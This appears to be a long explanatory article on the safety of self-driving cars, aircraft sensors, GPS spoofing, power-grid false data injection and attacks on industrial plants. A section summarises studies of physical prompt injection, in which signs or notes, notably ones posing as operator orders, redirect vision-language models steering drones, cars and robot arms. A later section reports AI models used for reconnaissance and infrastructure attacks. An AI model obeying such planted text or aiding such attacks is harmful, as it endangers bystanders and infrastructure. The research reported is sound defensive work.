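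Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody aboard, so fewer people could get hurt, which also makes the injury figures look better. The effect is probably small, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82 percent rarer in Waymo's data, and airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty.

The extra driving is harder to dismiss. Even at California's 1.92 miles of driving for each mile with a passenger, Waymo's figures imply about 66 percent fewer injury crashes per passenger-carrying mile than for a private car that always carries its driver. With the reduction of around 50 percent from the harsh test, almost none of that advantage would remain. If Waymo's cars replaced human driving and kept their 82 percent advantage, they would have to drive more than five times as far before crashes increased overall. Waymo's own estimate, that total driving would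 have to rise by more than 80 percent, is too low. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a walk or a bus ride adds traffic without removing a human driver.

### Can anyone say that the cars kill fewer people?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure them. If deaths occur at a constant rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. That chance falls to 5 percent when

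$$rn = \ln 20 \approx 3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If driverless cars travel $n$ miles without a death, we can be 95 percent confident that their true death rate is below $3/n$ per mile. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applied this rule to the human rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

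The US rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so the requirement is roughly 215 to 275 million miles. Waymo reached 271.3 million in June 2026 and, at about 50 million a quarter, would have passed 320 million by the end of September. That would be enough with no deaths, but in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the crash still counts because human crash rates also include blameless cars. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and showing that Waymo matches a rate of 1.1 takes about 430 million miles.

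The national rate is also a poor standard for cars that drive mostly on city streets. Teoh and colleagues give the figures for a better one. On non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas, human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026.

Waymo does not publish its number of fatal crashes, but its count of serious crashes includes them, so there should be no more than three unless police reports are missing. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have at most one fatal crash about 2 percent of the time, at most two about 6 percent, and at most three about 15 percent. The evidence for a lower death rate therefore meets the usual 5 percent standard only if at most one of the three crashes was fatal. Waymo says it has not driven enough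 miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The 95 percent reduction in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely, since serious crashes and deaths tend to have the same causes. But the death rate might not be lower if the cars' rare mistakes were unusually deadly. The formula also assumes that deaths are independent, which they wouldn't be if a flaw in the fleet's shared software caused several of them.

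### Mistakes that come from misunderstanding

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but also hit her. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact and responded as usual by pulling over, which dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues say the dragging probably added to her injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

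Pulling over is a sensible fallback state, the condition a machine enters when it cannot continue safely. After most collisions, pulling over clears the road and protects everyone involved. Here it caused harm because the software had misidentified what happened. Most human drivers who had just seen a person disappear in front of the car would not drive on, even if they had never heard of such a case.

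US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district counted at least 19 occasions on which a Waymo car had passed a stopped bus. Five came in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem. In December the company issued a recall, which meant reporting the defect to NHTSA and sending out another update. Many people also pass school buses illegally, but usually because they are distracted or in a hurry. Those causes don't apply to a Waymo car, so a fine or warning would not help. Engineers have to find the cause and correct it for the whole fleet.

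Robotaxis have also driven into floodwater and over fireworks. A person who has never seen a flooded underpass knows from other experience that water can be deep and that cars float poorly. A machine-learning driving system is trained mostly on driving data, and still water can look much like flat road to a sensor that measures shape.

More driving does not quickly solve this. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange situation and each occurs once in 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter will meet about 500 strange situations a quarter, or more than five a day. Yet after 271 million miles, it will probably still not have met about 66 of the 1,000 kinds, and it will have met many of the others only once or twice. Training to reduce the average error does little for such cases, because a program can perform badly in all of them and still score very well overall.

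Engineers can simulate rare situations, but only those they think of. A car can also ask remote staff for help, as Waymo's do about once every 200 miles in California. This works only when the software detects that something is wrong, and the Cruise car's software did not detect that its own conclusion was wrong.

### Harms that crash counts miss

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. One gap is that Waymo, to match police records, leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. A cyclist who falls while swerving around a robotaxi that has stopped suddenly is therefore not counted. Police records also miss crashes like this when human drivers cause them, but if robotaxis stop in unexpected places more often than people do, the comparison will favour the robotaxis. Waymo replies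 that its figures include every crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, which answers part of the objection.

Crash counts also leave out delays, such as an ambulance stuck behind a stranded robotaxi, and near misses. A near miss harms nobody, but a run of similar ones can reveal a danger long before the crash statistics do. California barred Waymo from its freeways based on evidence of this kind.

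### Why California closed its freeways to Waymo

Waymo started offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, its cars entered freeway construction zones, and the company stopped freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami while it worked on the problem. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It updated the software and resumed freeway service in late July.

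On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permits on 11 November and announced it by email on 17 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo vehicles "into active construction zones" where people and equipment are present (MyNewsLA, 2026, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*). It called the incursions an imminent hazard to public safety and said that earlier restrictions and corrections had not stopped them.

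Waymo said that the Route 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but this does not weaken the DMV's case, because the department was judging what was likely to happen if cars kept driving into places where people work on foot. A car at 65 miles an hour has almost seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25, and a road crew has little protection. The failure had also come back after a fix, as it had with the school buses, so there was less reason to trust the next fix.

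The bar does not conflict with Waymo's crash statistics either, because they cover only surface streets. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are too rare to show up yet. Waymo accepts that it has too few freeway miles for a comparison and plans to publish one when it has more. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways, so the statistics leave out a substantial part of ordinary driving.

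The California DMV could act this narrowly because of rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 and announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to The Robot Report, the rules let the DMV limit where a company's cars drive, how fast, in what weather and in what numbers. Waymo's cars could therefore stay on surface streets, where the evidence for them is strongest.

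Waymo also suspended freeway rides outside California. It had offered them in five of its operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It continued to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. To return to California's freeways without staff behind the wheel, it must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle. The DMV gave no date for a decision.

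## False readings and misleading signals that steer a machine

A controller acts on its sensor readings, so a person who changes what the sensors pick up can change what the machine does without using a password or touching its software. A broken sensor can have the same effect. The Waymo cars that drove into closed work zones misread scenes that nobody had arranged to mislead them, but an attacker can try to arrange a scene that causes the same kind of mistake.

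### One wrong sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with 189 people aboard. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had a sensor on each side to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too steep, the wing loses lift. The two sensors' readings differed by about 21 degrees. Mechanics had installed the left one the day before because of earlier instrument faults, and their test had missed its error.

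Boeing added a program called MCAS to the 737 MAX to improve its handling at steep angles. When the measured angle was too high, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). On that flight, the sensor's false reading persisted, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing everyone aboard.

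Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off a sensor. The sensor's wrong values then caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the ground.

Comparing the two sensors would have shown that at least one was wrong. In Boeing's redesign, MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and can never push harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. A similar rule made the overflow at the Taum Sauk reservoir more likely, because the pumps would stop only if both backup probes were wet. Whether to require agreement depends on whether failing to act or acting wrongly does more harm. A pump that fails to stop can wash away an embankment, whereas an airliner seldom needs MCAS and can crash if the system acts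 wrongly.

### Jammed and counterfeit satellite signals

A GPS receiver works out its position from faint radio signals that satellites send. Jamming drowns the signals in noise, so the receiver loses its position, and pilots usually notice at once. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the receiver computes a false position, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit. The airlines' trade association considers spoofing the greater danger for that reason, in IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). (GNSS is the general name for GPS and its Russian, Chinese and European counterparts.)

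Aircraft use satellite navigation signals for much more than navigation. The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map, so a false position can trigger a pull-up warning over flat land or suppress one near a mountain. Aircraft also broadcast their position to controllers and other aircraft, and use satellite time for text messages to air traffic control.

GPS signal losses doubled from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025, according to aircraft recordings that IATA collects from more than 300 operators. The rate was 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024. The recordings include losses that pilots don't report, but they can miss spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may not lose its signal. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing.

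The figures for spoofing are much rougher. Aviación al Día (2026), citing IATA's annual safety report, puts the rise in spoofing incidents between 2023 and 2025 at 193 percent, compared with 67 percent for jamming. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, also quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports more than 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents combined in 2024.

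Much of the spread probably comes from counting reports in one case and detected events in the other. Workshop slides from ICAO (2026), the UN's aviation agency, show that pilots reported only 2.6 to 8.1 percent of events between December 2025 and May 2026. With so few events reported, a campaign to encourage reporting could double the count even if the number of events stayed the same. The direction of the trend is fairly clear, but the 193 percent figure deserves little weight.

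The effects can outlast the false signal. According to the same slides, of 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea, about 74 percent were broadcasting a reliable position again once they left the area, but about 10 percent still had no usable assurance of their position when they reached the ocean. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than half an hour to recover.

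So far, the documented harm to airlines has mostly been diversions, changed routes and extra work for crews. FlightSafety, a pilot training company, notes that the NTSB's preliminary report on a fatal crash of a small aircraft in New Mexico in May 2026 mentions GPS jamming, but a preliminary report does not establish the cause. EASA (2026) added standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference to its advice in July. Airliners can also fall back on radio beacons, inertial sensors that track their own motion, and controllers with radar, but a machine that relies on GPS alone for its position has none of these alternatives.

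IATA names armed forces as the main source of deliberate interference. A military unit that jams GPS to protect itself from drones may intend no harm to an airliner passing overhead. For the airline, this is closer to an accident than an attack, even though the jamming is deliberate.

### Altered road signs

Anyone with a printer can also produce some of the signals that a driverless car takes in. Since about 2017, researchers have shown that certain printed patterns stuck to a road sign can make an image-recognition program miss the sign or mistake it for another. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently misled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving. Most other demonstrations used research programs that are not sold in cars.

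Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the most promising attack methods on four production cars from popular brands. They rebuilt three published attacks, each in two versions, and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph signs. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

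The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which targeted the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to its driver, so even the two successful cases do not show a car driving itself through a junction.

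Wang and colleagues offer one explanation. Three of the four cars remembered a sign once they had recognised it, and kept it in memory until they had passed it, even if the researchers covered the sign for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. Suppose the camera gets ten independent looks and the pattern hides the sign in 90 percent of them. The chance of hiding it throughout is only

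$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

Remembering signs from earlier looks makes a car less likely to miss a real sign but more likely to accept a fake one. If a fake sign is convincing in 10 percent of looks, the chance that the car recognises it at least once in ten looks is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent.

But memory cannot be the whole explanation. The car on which two attacks worked had this memory, while the one without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function. The cars' software probably also differs from the programs that researchers used to develop the patterns. The results are reassuring about those particular patterns, but they are little evidence of how the cars would withstand an attacker who can buy the same model and practise on it.

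### Written text that redirects a robot

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text, such as a plan to pick up a banana or an instruction to brake. These models can handle situations nobody programmed in advance, partly because they can read. Reading also creates a weakness that older image-recognition programs lack, because the model may treat words on a piece of paper in front of the camera as an instruction from its operator. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

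In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) built a program that searches for signs likely to change a model's decision. They tested the signs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL, using pictures left out of the search. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
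|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone choosing a roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Simulated drone looking for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving decisions from images of road scenes | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

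InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, and in the driving task adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely gave the attacker's answer unless the sign was present.

Burbano and colleagues also ran complete simulated flights in which a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed among the debris in 92 percent of flights when the debris-covered roof had a sign. In the test with the small robot car, another vehicle blocked the way and the right decision was to stop. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended moving forward because the sign suggested it was safe.

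The attacker in that study knows the robot's task. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed the attacker doesn't, and looked for text that would work whatever the user had asked. Across ten models in simulated streets and buildings, the attacks succeeded 16 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the model and task. On a small ground vehicle with a camera, they succeeded 80 to 98 percent of the time across six models.

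An attack counted as successful if a target word from the sign appeared in the model's output. In a question-answering task, a model that quoted the sign to reject it would therefore count as misled. The measure is better for the ground vehicle, which had to choose from a short list of movements. When the text was five metres from the vehicle, the attack's success rate fell to between 5 and 36 percent because the words were too small in the picture. A car at 30 mph covers five metres in less than 0.4 seconds, so a sheet of paper is a greater danger to a slow indoor robot than to a car. A larger sign would work from farther away, but more people would see it.

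*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study of why these attacks work, although it used no moving robot. The researchers photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked a model to plan how a robot arm should put a fruit in the blue basket. A note on the table carried one of 20 misleading messages or a harmless greeting. They ran 5,670 trials, using three arrangements of the table, three wordings of the command and ten repeats for each of three models.

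The misleading notes succeeded in 27.0 percent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 percent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never changed the plan. These averages depend on which 20 notes the researchers chose, and an attacker would use the most effective one. A note disguised as an order from the operator worked in 80 percent of trials on average across the three models, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked.

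Clearer commands did not always protect against misleading notes. When the command named only the right basket, notes proposing a new sorting rule had no effect. When it also stated the sorting rule, those notes succeeded in 38 percent of trials with Gemini and 20 percent with GPT-4o, apparently because there was now a rule for them to replace.

Samarakoon and colleagues split each success rate into how often the model mentioned the note in its explanation and how often it followed the note when it did:

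$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{mention}) \times P(\text{follow} \mid \text{mention})$$

GPT-4o mentioned the note in its explanation in 35.1 percent of cases and followed it in 76.7 percent of those, or about 27 percent of all cases. For Qwen, the rates were 24.2 percent and 20.7 percent, or 5 percent of all cases. Qwen was safer mainly because it rarely followed a note that it mentioned. However, the explanations are imperfect evidence of how the models made their choices, because the required format put the explanation after the choice of basket.

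None of the three studies tested a car on a public road, and the models they used were old by late 2026. The studies show that the weakness exists and varies widely between models, but they cannot show how often robots in use have accidents.

### False readings that agree with one another

Two sensors that disagree would have exposed the fault on the 737 MAX, and power grids rely on the same idea on a larger scale. A control centre gathers many readings, uses them to estimate the state of the whole network, and checks how well the readings fit the estimate. If $z$ is the list of readings and $x$ the true state, then

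$$z = Hx + e$$

where $H$ is a table that converts any state into the readings it should produce, and $e$ is the small error in each reading. The control centre calculates the estimate $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best. The remaining disagreement is $r = z - H\hat{x}$, and an alarm sounds if $r$ is larger than a set limit.

In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that some false readings can never set off this alarm. Suppose an attacker picks any false change in the state, $c$, and adds $Hc$ to the readings. The best-fitting estimate moves to $\hat{x} + c$, and the new disagreement is

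$$r' = (z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} = r$$

The false readings add $c$ to the estimate's error without making the alarm any more likely to sound. They exactly match what the gauges would show if the state had actually changed by $c$, so comparing them with one another cannot reveal that they are false.

Suppose the water tank has two gauges and the water is 2 metres deep. Both gauges should read the depth, so $H$ is a column of two ones, and the best estimate is the average of the two readings.

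| Readings | Estimated depth | Disagreement of each gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m and 2 m | 2 m | 0 and 0 |
| 3 m and 2 m | 2.5 m | +0.5 m and −0.5 m |
| 3 m and 3 m | 3 m | 0 and 0 |

Raising one gauge's reading by a metre shifts the estimate by half a metre, but the two gauges then visibly disagree. Raising both readings by a metre shifts the estimate by a full metre without creating a disagreement. If an attacker instead lowers both readings by a metre, a pump that should stop at 4 metres will keep running until the water reaches 5 metres, the top of the wall.

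Accidents can produce the same pattern. At Taum Sauk the main gauges all read too low, and if they were low by the same amount, comparing them would not have revealed the error. The alarm also has to tolerate ordinary measurement error, so someone who can alter only one gauge can still shift the estimate slightly without setting it off. If the alarm allows each gauge to differ from the estimate by 5 centimetres, that person can raise one reading by 10 centimetres and shift the estimate by 5.

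An attack on a real grid is harder than one on two gauges. The attacker has to know enough about the network to calculate $Hc$ and must alter all the affected readings together. *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (Mohammad, 2018) shows that such an attacker could profit by creating false congestion, which changes local electricity prices. Mohammad also tested the attack on a detection program running on a small computer, but that is far from a test on a working grid. The mathematics proves that this alarm can miss false readings, but how often anyone could exploit that depends on how well a utility guards its gauges and network data.

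### Defences and their limits

One remedy is to protect some readings so well that nobody can alter them. In the tank, one protected gauge is enough to expose a false reading on the other. For a grid, the attacker needs a false change $c$ that leaves every protected reading as it was. If $H_P$ is the part of $H$ for the protected readings, this means

$$H_P\,c = 0$$

The attack is impossible if the only solution is $c = 0$, which requires at least as many protected readings as the state has unknown quantities. A tank has one, but a large grid has thousands, so protecting enough readings is expensive. Physical protection also doesn't correct a gauge that was already wrong when an engineer installed it.

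Using different kinds of sensor makes it less likely that one cause will affect them all. A town could pair its pressure gauge with a float, and an aircraft can compare GPS with beacons and inertial sensors. Adding more sensors of a similar kind gives less protection. RTÉ mentions receivers that use several satellite systems to cope with interference. IATA agrees that these can improve reliability but questions whether they would work against jamming across the whole range of frequencies, which would drown out GPS and its counterparts together. Different sensors also cost more, and the machine needs a rule for which to trust when they conflict. If it has only two, it cannot tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong.

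Physical laws provide another check. The tank's pump can raise the water by at most 3 centimetres a minute. If both gauges jump from 2 metres to 3 in one minute, the readings must be false, even though they agree. Similarly, if an aircraft's GPS speed suddenly differs from its airspeed by more than any plausible wind could explain, the crew has reason to suspect the GPS.

A slow change in a false reading is much harder to catch than a sudden one. Suppose a town's engineers know the demand for water only to within half a cubic metre a minute. They cannot distinguish a false drift of half a centimetre a minute in the tank's level reading from a slight change in demand, and after 200 minutes the estimated level is wrong by a metre. A flow meter on the outlet would reduce this uncertainty, but an attacker could falsify its readings too. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, showed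 operators false readings while it did so.

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences for robots that read text in their surroundings. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attack success rate to 6.7 percent for GPT-4o and 0.3 percent for Gemini. Asking the model to check its plan in a separate step cut the rate to 4.1 and 2.9 percent, respectively. Both defences stopped every attack on Qwen. Covering all text in the image before the model received it stopped every attack on all three models.

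That last result is less useful than it sounds, because a robot that handles medicines has to read their labels. Burbano and colleagues raise the same objection for cars, which may need to obey a sign held by a road worker. Waymo's cars have had trouble with construction zones, so few people would want them to ignore written warnings.

A machine that detects a false reading also needs a fallback. The pump can stop for a while, and MCAS can stay off, but a drone without a reliable position reading still has to land somewhere. An attacker who only wants to interrupt a service may just need to trigger the check.

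### What encryption can protect

In 2016, Van Woensel and McCormack hoped that quantum cryptography would protect cyber-physical systems from hackers. Its best-known form lets two parties agree on a secret key and detect eavesdropping as they do so. They can use the key to keep their messages private and, with suitable methods, to check that nobody has altered them in transit.

This would help against one route for false data injection. If each gauge on the tank attaches to its readings a code that only it and the controller can compute, an intruder on the network between them cannot change a reading of 2 metres to 3 without detection. Ordinary cryptography can do this too, if the equipment is new enough to support it.

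Encryption and authentication protect a reading only after the gauge has produced it. If the gauge is stuck at 3 metres, the controller will receive "3 metres", encrypted and authenticated as coming from the right gauge. Even a flawless encrypted link between the 737 MAX's angle-of-attack sensor and its flight computer would have delivered the same wrong angle.

Satellite navigation is a partial exception because the sensor's input is a message. Satellites can add digital signatures that receivers check, which makes signals harder to counterfeit. Signatures do not prevent jamming, however, and a delayed copy of a genuine signal still has a valid signature but gives the receiver the wrong timing.

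A machine that reads a road sign or a note on a table usually cannot verify who wrote it. Burbano and colleagues point out that a smart speaker could accept commands only from members of its household, but that this approach fails in open places such as public streets, where a car has to respond to strangers, including the road worker with the sign. They conclude that such machines must judge whether an instruction suits their surroundings and their task. A car can usually obey a stranger's order to stop safely, but it should not obey an order to drive on when another vehicle is blocking the road, whoever gives it.

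## Attacks through the network on water, power and industrial plants

An attacker who gets into a controller over a network can cause harm directly, by starting a pump or rewriting the program that stops it, instead of having to trick the controller with a false sensor reading. Attackers have done this to water, power and industrial plants since at least 2000. Most of those attacks took skilled people a long time, but AI models can now do part of the work.

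### What it takes to cause physical harm

Suppose someone wants to flood the street below a town's water tank. They need access to the controller, for example through the modem that lets an operator check the water level from home. They need to know which pump fills which tank and how long it takes. They need enough control of the equipment to run the pump and keep the operator from stopping it. Finally, they need a way past the safety devices, such as a high-water switch that cuts the pump's power.

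The attack fails if any one of these is missing, so the chances multiply:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{knowledge}) \times P(\text{control}) \times P(\text{past safety})$$

Each factor is the chance that an attempt passes that step, given that it passed the earlier ones. With invented values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, one attempt in 400 succeeds. If a new tool raises the chance of understanding the plant from 0.1 to 0.8, one attempt in 50 succeeds. If the tool also reduces the work per attempt so much that attackers try ten times as many plants, the two changes together raise the expected number of floods eightyfold, even though the attackers have no new method. An overflow pipe would still bring the last factor, and therefore the product, close to zero.

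An attacker needs to know less to disrupt pumping than to cause a flood. Locking the operators out of the pump controls requires no knowledge of the tank.

Attackers used to have more trouble reaching industrial control systems. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) describes how plants relied for decades on keeping these systems isolated. Many owners have since connected them so that staff and contractors can work remotely. Learning how the equipment works was also harder. In Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, which sells security for industrial plants, said attackers might once have had to obtain the devices or pore over manuals. Knowledge of a particular plant is harder to get than knowledge of its equipment, because public manuals don't explain details such as which valve supplies the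 local hospital.

### Earlier attacks

In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, Australia, kept failing, and engineers spent weeks looking for faults. A man who had worked for the company that installed the control system was sending commands to the pumping stations by radio, after the council had turned him down for a job. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, streams and the grounds of a hotel. Most outsiders can't do much damage because they lack the knowledge of the system that an insider like him already has.

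Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed. It also spread to tens of thousands of other computers but did no physical damage there, because it was designed for the equipment at one plant. This required detailed knowledge of that equipment, which almost certainly took the resources of a state to gather.

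On 23 December 2015, intruders took over operators' screens at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. Power was back within about six hours because crews could still drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand, without the computers.

A year later, part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour. This time the attackers had written a program that could send commands to the breakers on its own. Such a program can run at more substations at once than a person can operate by hand, so automation removed one limit on the size of an attack.

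In 2017, attackers got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. This separate set of controllers shuts the plant down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Their software, now known as Triton, apparently contained a mistake that made the safety system stop the plant, and investigators then found the intrusion. A mechanical relief valve has no software to attack, but if the last protection is a networked computer, an attacker may be able to defeat it in much the same way as the equipment it protects.

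### What AI adds for the attacker

Security specialists told Axios that AI reduces the time and expertise attackers need to understand specialised equipment and exploit existing weaknesses, but does not fundamentally change how they break into these plants.

The best official evidence for this is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), by the NSA, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency), FBI, DOE and EPA. A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is a small, rugged computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. In August 2026, the five US agencies reported that attackers were using AI and public information to write programs aimed at Siemens controllers in US plants. The programs are disguised as ordinary monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory. The most frequent targets included factories, energy companies, waterworks and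 chemical plants.

The agencies think most of this activity is reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. An attacker who can change a controller's memory still needs to know which change would do damage, but reading that memory for months can reveal a good deal about the plant, even without a manual or an insider.

Stuxnet attacked two of the controller families on the agencies' list, the S7-300 and S7-400. In 2010, writing such a program took a team with rare skills. Sixteen years later, both families are still in use, and attackers can get much of the general knowledge they need from an AI model. The list also includes controllers that perform safety functions, as the ones in Saudi Arabia did.

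A series of break-ins at Mexican government bodies gives some idea of how far AI could take an attacker in early 2026. Dragos, an industrial security company, studied them with another firm, Gambit Security. They found that an unidentified intruder had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for reconnaissance, writing tools and moving through office networks, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. One victim was the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey. VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* reports that Claude identified a link to the control systems as a valuable target, although the intruder did not appear to have deep industrial expertise. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

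### Two tests from October 2026

Newer models have gone further in a laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on tests by Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and government contractor. In eight scenarios on unfamiliar industrial systems in the firm's isolated laboratory, AI models met every objective, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes. They got from a breach at the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes.

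That leaves little time for a person to react. If the water in the tank on the hill stood at 4 metres on a quiet night, an intruder that fast could make the tank overflow about 49 minutes after entering the network. The tank would overflow only if its safety devices also failed, and the 16 minutes do not include the time taken to break in.

Eight successes are also a small sample. If each scenario independently had a 69 percent chance of success, all eight would still succeed about one time in twenty. The scenarios were not a random selection of plants either, and a laboratory is unlikely to reproduce the undocumented repairs and odd wiring of a waterworks that several contractors have extended over thirty years.

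Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result. On 2 September, the firm released a report on AI attackers together with a product that defends against them (Booz Allen, 2026). It reported tests of 18 American and Chinese models and said that a leading one could take full control of a network without human guidance. The firm designed the scenarios and gains customers if the results are alarming, though this does not make its findings false.

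The other test measured planning. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. Of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts, while three that Frenos counted as frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent.

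If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model had about 252, so chance cannot explain differences that large. But a low score could mean either that a model lacked the knowledge or that its developer had trained it to refuse. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot find out which explanation is right. Frenos also sells security to companies that would worry about the result.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a model on its own servers, but it cannot take back a downloaded copy. The best open-weight model from outside the United States succeeded 36.2 percent of the time, and the best American one succeeded 5.2 percent of the time. Frenos used a fairly simple set-up to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one could have raised their scores.

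A plan that works on paper may still fail at a plant. Suppose it has ten steps, each of which works 80 percent of the time. The chance that all ten work at the first try is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

An AI agent can easily retry a failed step. With up to three tries, each step succeeds 99.2 percent of the time, and the whole plan succeeds about 92 percent of the time. But each extra try gives the plant's staff another chance to notice the attack. If they detect and stop one try in twenty, the attack succeeds about 49 percent of the time, and if they stop one in five, it succeeds about 6 percent of the time. An AI agent's ability to keep retrying is therefore most dangerous at plants where nobody is watching the network.

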